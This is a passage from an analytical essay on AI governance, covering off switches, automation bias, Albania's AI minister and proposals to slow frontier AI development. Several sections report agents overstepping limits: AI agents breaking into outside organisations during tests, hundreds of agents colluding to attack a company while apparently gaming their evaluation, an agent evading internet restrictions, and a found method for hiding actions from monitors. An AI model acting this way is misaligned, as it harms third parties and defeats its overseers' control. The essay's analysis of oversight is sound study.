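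Luck compares two futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence gives people marvellous technology, which slowly corrupts them until they decide to attack every alien civilization that might threaten their luxury. In the first, the system can't act against people's wishes, and they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the system can act against their wishes, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better. He concludes that people should want to be as free as possible without ruling out interference for the right reasons. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents have to dominate their children to some extent because the alternatives would be worse for the children.

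Luck's example shows that domination could be worth accepting, but it doesn't show that the people under it are free. It also assumes that the machine is right. In practice, people would have to decide whether to give the machine power before they knew how it would use it. Nobody can guarantee that an AI system is good by defining it that way, as philosophers can with God. The comparison with children is also limited, because children usually grow up. Luck accepts that adults differ from children here, and says he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

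### Whether an off switch would help

A benevolent superintelligence might escape Pettit's objection if people could really switch it off, because it would then govern only as long as they let it. Sparrow says that the ultimate check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it, and he rejects AI rule largely because he expects a superintelligence to defeat any attempt to overthrow it.

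On Pettit's account, an AI system that rules directly will almost always dominate the people under it, however kind it is. Any legitimate government by AI would therefore have to be a form of delegation rather than direct rule.

The off switch also has to work without the machine's cooperation. A master who promises to free any slave who asks is still a master if he can break the promise. People who rely on a superintelligence to step down on request are in a similar position, and it might also persuade them never to ask. Sparrow considers a system built so that it could never want to act against people's interests, but he doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. The limits could also backfire, because a system with fixed motives couldn't adjust if its idea of people's interests came to differ from their own.

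Even a reliable switch wouldn't protect everyone. Suppose a system's decisions benefit 60 of every 100 citizens and harm the other 40. If removing the system takes a majority vote, the 40 can't remove it on their own. That is why Pettit also asks for ways to contest particular decisions. For an AI government, this would mean something like a human court with the power to cancel the system's decisions and enough time to understand them.

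After describing the institutions of a free republic in 1997, Pettit wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could keep them going. Luck takes this as a hint that Pettit might be more open to AI than Sparrow is, though he allows that Pettit may have been speaking figuratively. A machine could perhaps help maintain a republic without being in charge of it, for instance by detecting corruption.

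### When people think the machine can't be wrong

People might also stop wanting to contest an AI's decisions. Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, argues that a superintelligence could seem so capable that people would treat it as infallible and accept whatever it decided, which he calls a "technocratic theocracy". He compares its computing power with God's omnipotence, its access to data with omniscience, and its presence on every connected device with omnipresence. He doesn't think it would really have divine powers or inherent moral authority, but he is concerned that people would see it as if it did.

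His everyday example is a one-dollar pocket calculator, which nobody checks when it multiplies two five-digit numbers. He then imagines a superintelligence that has ended a third world war and prevented a dozen others, and whose ethics nobody questions any longer. One day it names a hundred people who must die for the good of future generations, and he asks how the public would react. He expects some people to accept such decisions because of the system's record, while others might object strongly.

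It is reasonable to trust a calculator because anyone who doubts its answer can work it out on paper. It is dangerous to extend that trust to questions where nobody can check the answer independently. Even if the system prevented wars, its success would show only that it was good at preventing them, not that those hundred people had to die.

Uyar offers a scenario but no evidence that people would behave this way. Luck cites two studies that slightly support it. In one, people drew parallels between AI and divine beings, and in the other, thinking about God made people more willing to accept AI in decision-making. But accepting a machine's recommendation in a study is very different from letting it kill someone. Theocracies have usually had priests, and whoever interpreted the system's decisions for the public could gain much of the power that Uyar gives to the machine.

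Widespread belief that the machine is infallible would also create a problem for Estlund's test. If no reasonable person objected any longer, the machine's claim to rule might seem to pass. But if people had formed that belief by listening to the machine, their agreement would be weak evidence that it deserved to rule. A government could check whether its officials still exercised judgement by putting deliberate mistakes into the system's recommendations and counting how many they caught.

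## How much AI decides today, and whether it stays within its authority

Some of the disagreement about rule by AI is about values, but much of it is about facts that people can already check. Kulveit and colleagues expect officials to keep signing decisions that software has made, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep supervising AI and overruling it. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on AI systems pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend. On every view, it matters whether a society can take back a decision it has handed over.

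It matters who has the last word on decisions that involve AI, whether people still overrule the AI when it is wrong, whether AI systems keep to what people have authorised, and how hard it is to withdraw one. The evidence is patchy, and much of it comes from governments and companies describing their own systems.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a cabinet post to an AI system called Diella. He said it would be immune to bribes and favouritism and would make public tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). In Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he promises that Diella will manage and award every public tender, though the government had not explained how people would oversee the system. If Diella had awarded every tender, it would have made the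 final decisions on a large part of Albania's public spending.

Diella started as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians get most government services. Enio Kaso directs AI at AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025), a radio interview from the month after the appointment, he said that people could ask Diella for a family certificate and get a digitally sealed one within seconds. His plans for procurement were more modest than Rama's. The software would draft a tender's terms, help set the criteria for bidders and estimate a maximum price, and the person who accepted its suggestions would always be responsible for them. This matches the stage in the tax example where software recommends and an inspector signs.

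A year after the appointment, Diella had no staff, building or budget of its own, according to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Journalists from the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network had found that its role in tenders was unclear. Reida Kashta, who heads Albania's procurement agency, told them the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told the German broadcaster DW there was no public evidence that the system had begun making decisions on its own. Nobody seems to have identified a tender that Diella awarded.

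On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new procurement model, according to Vizion Plus' *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026), but this too is mostly a plan. He said the government was ready to start building the system, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Businesses would no longer have to collect documents before bidding, because Diella would draw on more than 40 public registers. Diella would also supervise the technical specifications, price limits and evaluation of bids. The agency, a government body, adds that humans will still make the decisions.

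Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, and said losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. In 24 Orë's *Rama*, he calls a procurement process run entirely by AI a dream of his and says it is complicated but people are working on it.

The timetable is unclear. The economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year, according to the Media and Information Agency's undated announcement *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. But the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, from 7 October 2026, reports her saying that its use would begin "within autumn". The earlier date is hard to believe, since Rama was not ready to start building until mid-November.

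So far, Diella has answered questions and issued documents. A video message in its name claimed more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Rama says Albanians once had to queue and pay a bribe to get a birth certificate, so online certificates are a real improvement. But the facts on the certificate are already in a register, so there is hardly anything for the software to decide.

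Prosecutors have been investigating AKSHI, the agency that built Diella. They accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets and charged the agency's director, her deputy and two owners of technology companies. In August the case was still open, and prosecutors had not yet indicted any of the four. The suspect tenders do not include Diella's development, and El País reports no sign that anyone has used Diella to commit irregularities.

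The case weakens Rama's argument for Diella, although it is no evidence that Diella itself is corrupt. Software that can't take a bribe still runs on rules and data that people choose. An official who wanted a particular firm to win could write the eligibility criteria to suit that firm, and the award would look impartial. The official would then be making the final decision, much as Davidson and Carvalho would expect. The government also never named anyone as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition Democratic Party has taken the question to the Constitutional Court.

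Ordinary reform may have achieved more than the AI minister. Rama said in his November speech that 31 per cent of procurement procedures in 2012 involved direct negotiation without competition, compared with 2.4 per cent last year. He chose those figures to defend his record, but if they are right, nearly all of the improvement came without help from an AI minister.

If the new system does start work, its records could show who has the final say. They would need to include the software's top-ranked bidder, the official's choice, how long the official spent on the file, and which award stood after any appeal. If officials and judges sometimes reject the software's top choice and their decision stands, people have the final say. If they never do, the time spent on each file would help show whether anyone was still checking the software's rankings.

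### Half a government within two years

The United Arab Emirates has a much larger plan. In April 2026 its cabinet announced that AI agents would deliver half of government services within two years, according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026). The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, wrote that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". In August, when more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop on the project, one official instead put humans in charge, summing up the message as "Human leads, AI enables", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

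*UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the cabinet has since approved a strategy and a shared platform for ministries to build and run agents, with partners that include Microsoft and Google Cloud. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, wants a fully "AI-native" government by 2027, according to The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government*.

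We can tell little about AI's authority from a target of 50 per cent unless we know what is being counted. Suppose a government offers 1,000 services and handles ten million cases a year, of which nine million come from 100 simple services such as renewing a licence. If agents ran only those 100 services, they would handle 90 per cent of the cases but 10 per cent of the services, and perhaps none of the decisions that people dispute. Mohamed Roushdy, the chief information officer of a finance company, says in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that he thinks the UAE can reach 50 per cent if it includes services where AI only assists, especially simple ones with many users. He expects problems of trust and accountability to hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

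The way the government judges its ministries could matter more than the target. Sheikh Mohammed said it would measure performance by speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI. An official who overrules an agent slows the service down. Unless the quality measure credits catching mistakes, a ministry that wants a good score has a reason to discourage overruling.

The announcements so far give targets and partners. It would be more useful to know how many decisions take effect without anyone looking at them, broken down by what is at stake for the person affected.

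### Whether people still overrule AI

Researchers have tested whether experts catch mistakes planted in a system's recommendations. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten grades were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

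| Radiologists | Share of scans graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Share graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The radiologists were all free to ignore the suggestions, but when a suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group answered correctly less than half the time. The experiment was small, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. In the main round, 30 per cent of the suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. But that many errors should have made the radiologists more suspicious, so the result is still worrying.

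In other settings, people have been willing to ignore software. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the judges changed their practice at first, then drifted back towards their old habits. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched a forecasting model make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had seen the model do better. Judges are used to having the final say and have no supervisor timing them, so they may be unusually hard to influence. An inspector with a queue of files would probably find it harder to ignore the software.

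An official who overrules software's yes-or-no decisions reduces errors only if more than half of her reversals are right. Suppose the software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong, and she reverses 50. If 40 of those 50 were mistakes, she corrects 40 errors and adds 10, which brings the total down to 70. If only 10 were mistakes, the total rises to 130. Getting more than half right becomes harder as the software improves, because there are fewer mistakes to find.

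*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Results like this give an organisation a respectable reason to stop letting people override the software. The organisation might make fewer mistakes for a while, but it would also lose the people best placed to notice if the software got worse.

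People also take advice from AI in their private lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) used an automated classifier to assess about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a single week. The classifier flagged a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality in about one conversation in 1,300, of distorting their value judgements in one in 2,100, and of leading them to act against their own values in one in 6,000. It flagged milder risks in roughly one in 50 to one in 70. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and then regretted it.

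These rates are low, but for a chatbot with a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day, one in 6,000 would be nearly 17,000. Users also tended to rate the flagged conversations more favourably than others, so a company that trained its models to please users might make the problem worse.

Claude classified the conversations, flagging those that could distort someone's judgement, but the researchers could seldom tell whether a flagged conversation had done so. Anthropic took part in the research, and two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. None of this makes the numbers wrong, but it would be good if someone else repeated the work on other companies' chatbots.

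AI might also talk people out of overruling it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The AI outperformed debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than questionnaire answers because people had to give up money. But the paper is a preprint, and its participants had agreed to listen by signing up, whereas voters can refuse.

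An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), involved nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. The methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. Persuasion gives AI influence rather than authority, but it could make AI harder to overrule. An official who questions an advanced system might get a fluent, convincing defence of a wrong answer, whereas the radiologists saw only a grade.

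In AI research, people seem to be handing work over to AI quickly. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure covers work that Claude directs under human supervision, so "led" doesn't mean that Claude made the final decisions. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings, and a model might overrate its own contribution. A different definition of a unit of work could also change the percentage a lot.

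Even if the 26 per cent is accurate, it doesn't measure how often researchers rejected Claude's proposals, or whether they were right to. A high share would still fit Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of people supervising machines if researchers often rejected proposals for good reason. Almost no rejections could mean that Claude was very good or that nobody was checking. To find out, outside raters could review a sample of the projects, and Anthropic could plant flawed proposals among the real ones.

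The most informative experiment would test officials in an ordinary office with their usual workload. They would know that some of the AI's recommendations contained planted mistakes, but not which ones. Researchers would count the officials' wrong decisions on those files and compare them with those of colleagues who worked on the same files without AI. If the officials with AI made no more wrong decisions than their colleagues, they would still be exercising their own judgement. If they did as badly as the inexperienced radiologists, their signatures would be mostly a formality.

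### Whether AI agents keep to what people have authorised

An official can overrule an AI's recommendation before anything happens, but an AI agent may act before anyone can stop it. In 2026, several of the leading developers' agents did things that nobody had authorised.

In the most serious known case, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in July when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

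METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly. The breaches went back to April. One of the models released software that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September.

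In another incident that month, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Both companies paused some of their work after these incidents.

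The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found similar behaviour in a simulation. It gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra a task in a simulated computer network, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model carried out a complete attack on targets outside its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, so greater ability didn't make the newer model more obedient in this test. No real system was at risk, and a model with its safeguards on might behave differently.

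These incidents are evidence against relying on restricted access alone. Narayanan and Kapoor want to limit what a system can reach, but agents at both companies reached things they weren't supposed to. The staff were partly to blame, since connecting a test to a real network by mistake is a security failure whatever the agent does next. Better engineering would probably prevent many such cases.

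They also fall well short of a takeover. As far as the companies have disclosed, no agent prevented its operators from stopping it. The agents in the Hugging Face attack seem to have been trying to get a good score, and there's no sign that they sought lasting control. Still, 700 agents acting together against an outside company is much closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear than one program misreading an instruction. Omohundro hoped that AI systems would monitor one another, but these agents helped one another instead.

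It took people a while to notice these incidents. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents a week after it ended, and Anthropic disclosed its earliest breach more than three months after it happened. Those delays did limited damage in 2026, but they would matter much more if agents ran a payment system or a power grid.

Nobody outside the companies can work out how common such behaviour is, because the disclosures don't include the number of times agents ran without incident. Tests could help estimate the rate, but they would need many runs. If testers see no violations in *n* independent runs, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. So 300 clean runs only show that the rate is probably below 1 per cent. Showing that it is probably below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean runs, and even then a company that ran a million agents a day could expect up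 to ten violations daily.

In a convincing test, independent evaluators would give agents realistic tasks with the normal safeguards on and something useful just outside the agents' authority. The agents must be unable to tell that they are being tested. If violations became rarer with each generation of models, even as the models got better at escaping restrictions, Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in control would look justified. If violations became more common, or agents began hiding them or resisting shutdown, the takeover view would gain a lot of support.

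### What it costs to take a decision back

Governments have withdrawn automated systems, sometimes within days. In 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic stopped English schools from holding A-level exams, which largely determine university admission. The exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust teachers' estimated grades, mainly so that each school's results would resemble its past ones. Students got their results on 13 August, and nearly 40 per cent of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. After protests, the government dropped the algorithm on 17 August and gave students the teachers' grades where these were higher.

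After the reversal, about 38 per cent of A-levels received one of the top two grades, up from about 25 per cent in 2019. This left many universities with more students who met their conditions than they had planned for. But the government could act in four days because it already had another set of grades for everyone.

Australia took much longer to withdraw Robodebt, a scheme for recovering welfare overpayments that began operating on a large scale in 2016. Its software used simple arithmetic to spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights, then compared the result with the income the person had reported while receiving benefits.

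Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the software would count $1,000 as undeclared income for each fortnight she was on benefits, and she would get a letter about a debt she didn't owe. She would then have to prove the letter wrong, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

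Members of an appeals tribunal could overrule Robodebt in individual cases, but their decisions had little effect on the scheme as a whole. In 2017 they found that debts based on averaged income alone had no legal basis. The department neither appealed against those decisions nor applied them to anyone else, so most people went on receiving the same letters. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful and stopped raising them. The following year it promised refunds.

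In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected around A$751 million from 381,000 of them. On top of refunds, the government paid A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission, which reported in 2023, heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

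The technology did little to keep Robodebt going. It was easy to switch off, but ministers and senior officials defended it for more than three years, partly because the government was counting on the savings. This supports the constructivists, since people chose the scheme, kept it and finally ended it. But a government this slow to give up faulty arithmetic might be even slower to give up an advanced AI system that was usually right and that its ministries needed every day.

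Both governments also still had people who could do the work. Suppose an office has 500 staff who each handle 20 cases a week, and it keeps only 50 of them after installing an AI system. If it had to switch the system off, the remaining staff could handle 1,000 of the 10,000 cases that came in each week. After six months the backlog would be 234,000 cases, even if nobody had forgotten how to do the job. Keeping 250 staff would reduce the backlog to 130,000, but the office would lose much of the saving that made the system attractive.

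A government could test whether it is still able to take work back from an AI system before it needs to. Once a year, it could run part of a service without the system for a month and record the delays, errors and cost. If the cost stayed about the same from year to year, the government would still be able to take the work back. If the cost kept rising, officials would learn, while there were still experienced people to rehire, that they were losing that ability.

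## Preparing by limiting what is built

If nobody builds the AI systems most capable of ruling, no country will have to take power back from them. Some people therefore want to prohibit these systems, at least until developers can show that people would stay in control. Others would keep building them, but more slowly.

### Aguirre's gates

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants governments to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. He thinks people could no more control a superintelligence than a fern could control General Motors, even if the company's bylaws required managers to do what the fern wanted.

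Aguirre worries most about AI systems that are strongly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, because that combination makes people effective and would let a machine replace them entirely. He calls a system strongly autonomous if it can carry out long, complex tasks in the real world without much supervision. It is strongly general if it can do many kinds of task, including ones its developers never trained it for, and strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best. A self-driving car is autonomous and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is expert, but both are narrow.

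His rules get stricter as a system gains these properties. A "safety case" is a developer's documented argument that the risk of major harm is below an agreed level.

| System | To train it | To release it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | No requirements | No requirements |
| Strong in one | No requirements | Depends on the risk, possibly an approved safety case |
| Strong in two | Register with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
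| Strong in all three | Get a safety and security plan approved first | Guarantees of safety and control, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| Above either limit on computing power | Prohibited | Prohibited |

So Aguirre wouldn't ban AGI outright. He would let developers build it if they could guarantee that people could control it, and he expects companies to hold off until then. But by his definitions, some of the agents that companies ran in 2026 probably already had all three properties. Governments following his plan today would have to license or withdraw existing systems, which is harder than stopping companies from building new ones.

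He measures computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training could use at most 10²⁷ FLOP, more than anyone had used when he wrote, and a system in use could perform at most 10²⁰ FLOP per second. He estimates that 100 of Nvidia's newest chips, costing about $5 million, could perform 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A system at the limit would therefore need about 10,000 chips, costing about $500 million.

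A fixed cap would soon become too loose. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If advanced AI followed the same trend, in five years developers could do with about 10²⁵ FLOP what takes 10²⁷ now. The cap would have to fall about a hundredfold to prevent the same systems from being built, and it might then cover computers that many ordinary businesses own.

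Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps because so few companies make the hardware. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes the vast majority of those chips. Each chip could hold a secret key and run only with permission from a remote "governor", granted for a little computation at a time. Officials could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the message and reply take ten milliseconds in total, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away.

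The governor could switch a system off just by not renewing its licence. This would work even if the system didn't cooperate, unless somebody broke the lock or the system persuaded the governor to keep renewing.

Because regulation takes years, Aguirre would start with liability. For systems with all three properties, developers would have to pay for any harm, even if they had been careful. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, and judges could halt dangerous work. If developers showed that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, the ordinary rules would apply and victims would have to prove fault.

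Suppose a system would earn its developer $50 million but had a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of harm. If victims could prove fault only a fifth of the time, the developer would expect to pay $20 million and would still build it. Under strict liability, where victims don't have to prove fault, the developer would expect to pay $100 million and would not build it. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody could sue after a successful takeover. Aguirre agrees that preventing large-scale harm ultimately requires regulation.

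Aguirre would build what he calls Tool AI instead of AGI. This includes expert systems for particular jobs, general systems at roughly human level, and "oracles" that answer questions but don't act. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, so the caps would leave room for a lot of useful science. Developers could also combine several tools into a larger system whose workings people could follow. Aguirre hopes that the most important properties, such as whether a person can shut the system down, can be proved mathematically. The Riemann proof makes that hope more realistic, though someone would still have to define "shut down" precisely enough for a computer to check.

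It would be hard to keep an oracle from becoming an agent. Aguirre admits that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous, because someone might only need to connect it to software that carries out its advice. His caps also wouldn't stop officials from deferring to weak software, as Australian officials did with Robodebt's arithmetic. The caps would mainly help keep AI systems removable, since a tool that can't make plans can't resist being switched off.

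### Three calls for restraint

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a much shorter proposal. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, its signatories want to ban the development of superintelligence until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 700 people had signed on the first day, including Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). By June 2026 the institute had counted 134,015 signatures.

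In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wanted the option to slow development in case it became necessary, but didn't ask for a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

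In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with an employee's access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* added principles for a law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in detail.

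| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who would enforce it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, March 2025 | Computing above the caps, and AGI without guarantees of control | National regulators, later joined by an international agency | An agreement between countries to raise the caps |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Nobody named | Scientific consensus and public support |
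| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | Nobody yet; the US would help develop the tools | Nothing to end |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Progress too fast for safety work to keep up | Companies, with evaluators checking, then governments | No stated end |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Using a much more capable model to improve its successors for 60 to 90 days; training or releasing models whose safety lags behind their abilities | A government agency | The wait runs out unless the agency extends it; a block ends when safety catches up |

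The October signatories ask for the strictest rule, but they also leave the most questions open. They don't say how anyone would recognise superintelligence before building it, or who would decide whether scientists agreed. The employees' letter was easier to sign because it doesn't commit anyone to slowing down.

Amodei's waiting period would matter most if AI systems became very fast at building their successors. Suppose each system took 30 days to build a better one. A 90-day wait would cut the number of generations from about twelve a year to three. If each generation took nine months to build, the same wait would add only a third to that time. Safety research is exempt, and a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements instead of one large one, so a regulator would need clear definitions.

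Amodei also prefers limiting models' abilities to limiting computing power. Computing power is easy to calculate before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Abilities are closer to what people fear, but developers may discover them only after training. Aguirre calls it "a dangerous road" to build a system and then decide whether it is deeply unsafe, because by then there will be pressure to use it and somebody might steal it.

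Elon Musk doubts that research will slow but says companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a release wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. *Alex Amadori's Shortform* makes a similar objection to Amodei's June essay, saying that the world has to restrict the development of powerful AI and not just its deployment. Amodei's November principles partly meet this objection because they would also let authorities block training and internal use, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

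### How restraint has fared

OpenAI paused training several times in 2026. Its chief executive, Altman, said that the Hugging Face attack had forced a pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August the company announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason: early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

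Even a short pause in training can evidently be useful. After an agent got around its internet limits in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed that too, but the evaluators hadn't verified the repair.

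Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026, before it started slowing down. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company with a big lead loses the least by pausing, so the new policy allows for restraint mainly when Anthropic has the least to lose, as one would expect from the game with two rivals.

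But Anthropic then held back without such a lead. In August it said that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In November it put off the first stage of training its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

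Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors, far less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. He describes his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, Diario TI reports. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, smaller research projects continued during the delay, and Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier in November. Outsiders can't yet tell how much the delay will slow Anthropic's progress.

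Not all other companies followed. Meta delayed its Muse model, as Wang pointed out, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article hostile to Amodei's plan.

Investors didn't obviously punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced it, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. Investors may have been reacting to something else, since Amodei also wrote that Claude was helping the company replace outside software, and shares in Salesforce and Adobe fell.

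The US government has so far refused to slow AI development. CBS News reported that President Trump said in September the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions, but Trump could still veto any law that imposed them.

The pauses count against Ellul's idea that nobody really chooses between a faster method and a slower one. Companies gave up weeks of work in a close race. But they chose when to start again, and OpenAI was mostly repairing problems that threatened its own business. No company has yet held back for a year while a rival pulled ahead. January will be a small test, because Amodei has promised to extend the delay if security and alignment haven't improved enough.

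### Cheats, rivals and late cures

Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI to encryption, which governments failed to contain, while Aguirre compares AI chips to enriched uranium. Each comparison fits part of the problem. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips, which inspectors can look for, but the finished model is a file that a thief can copy. Governments therefore have a better chance of preventing the next system than of recalling one that has spread.

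A waiting period is harder to check than a chip, because inspectors have to know what a company's staff are using each model for. Amodei's embedded evaluators could find this out, but Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies haven't given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect intellectual property.

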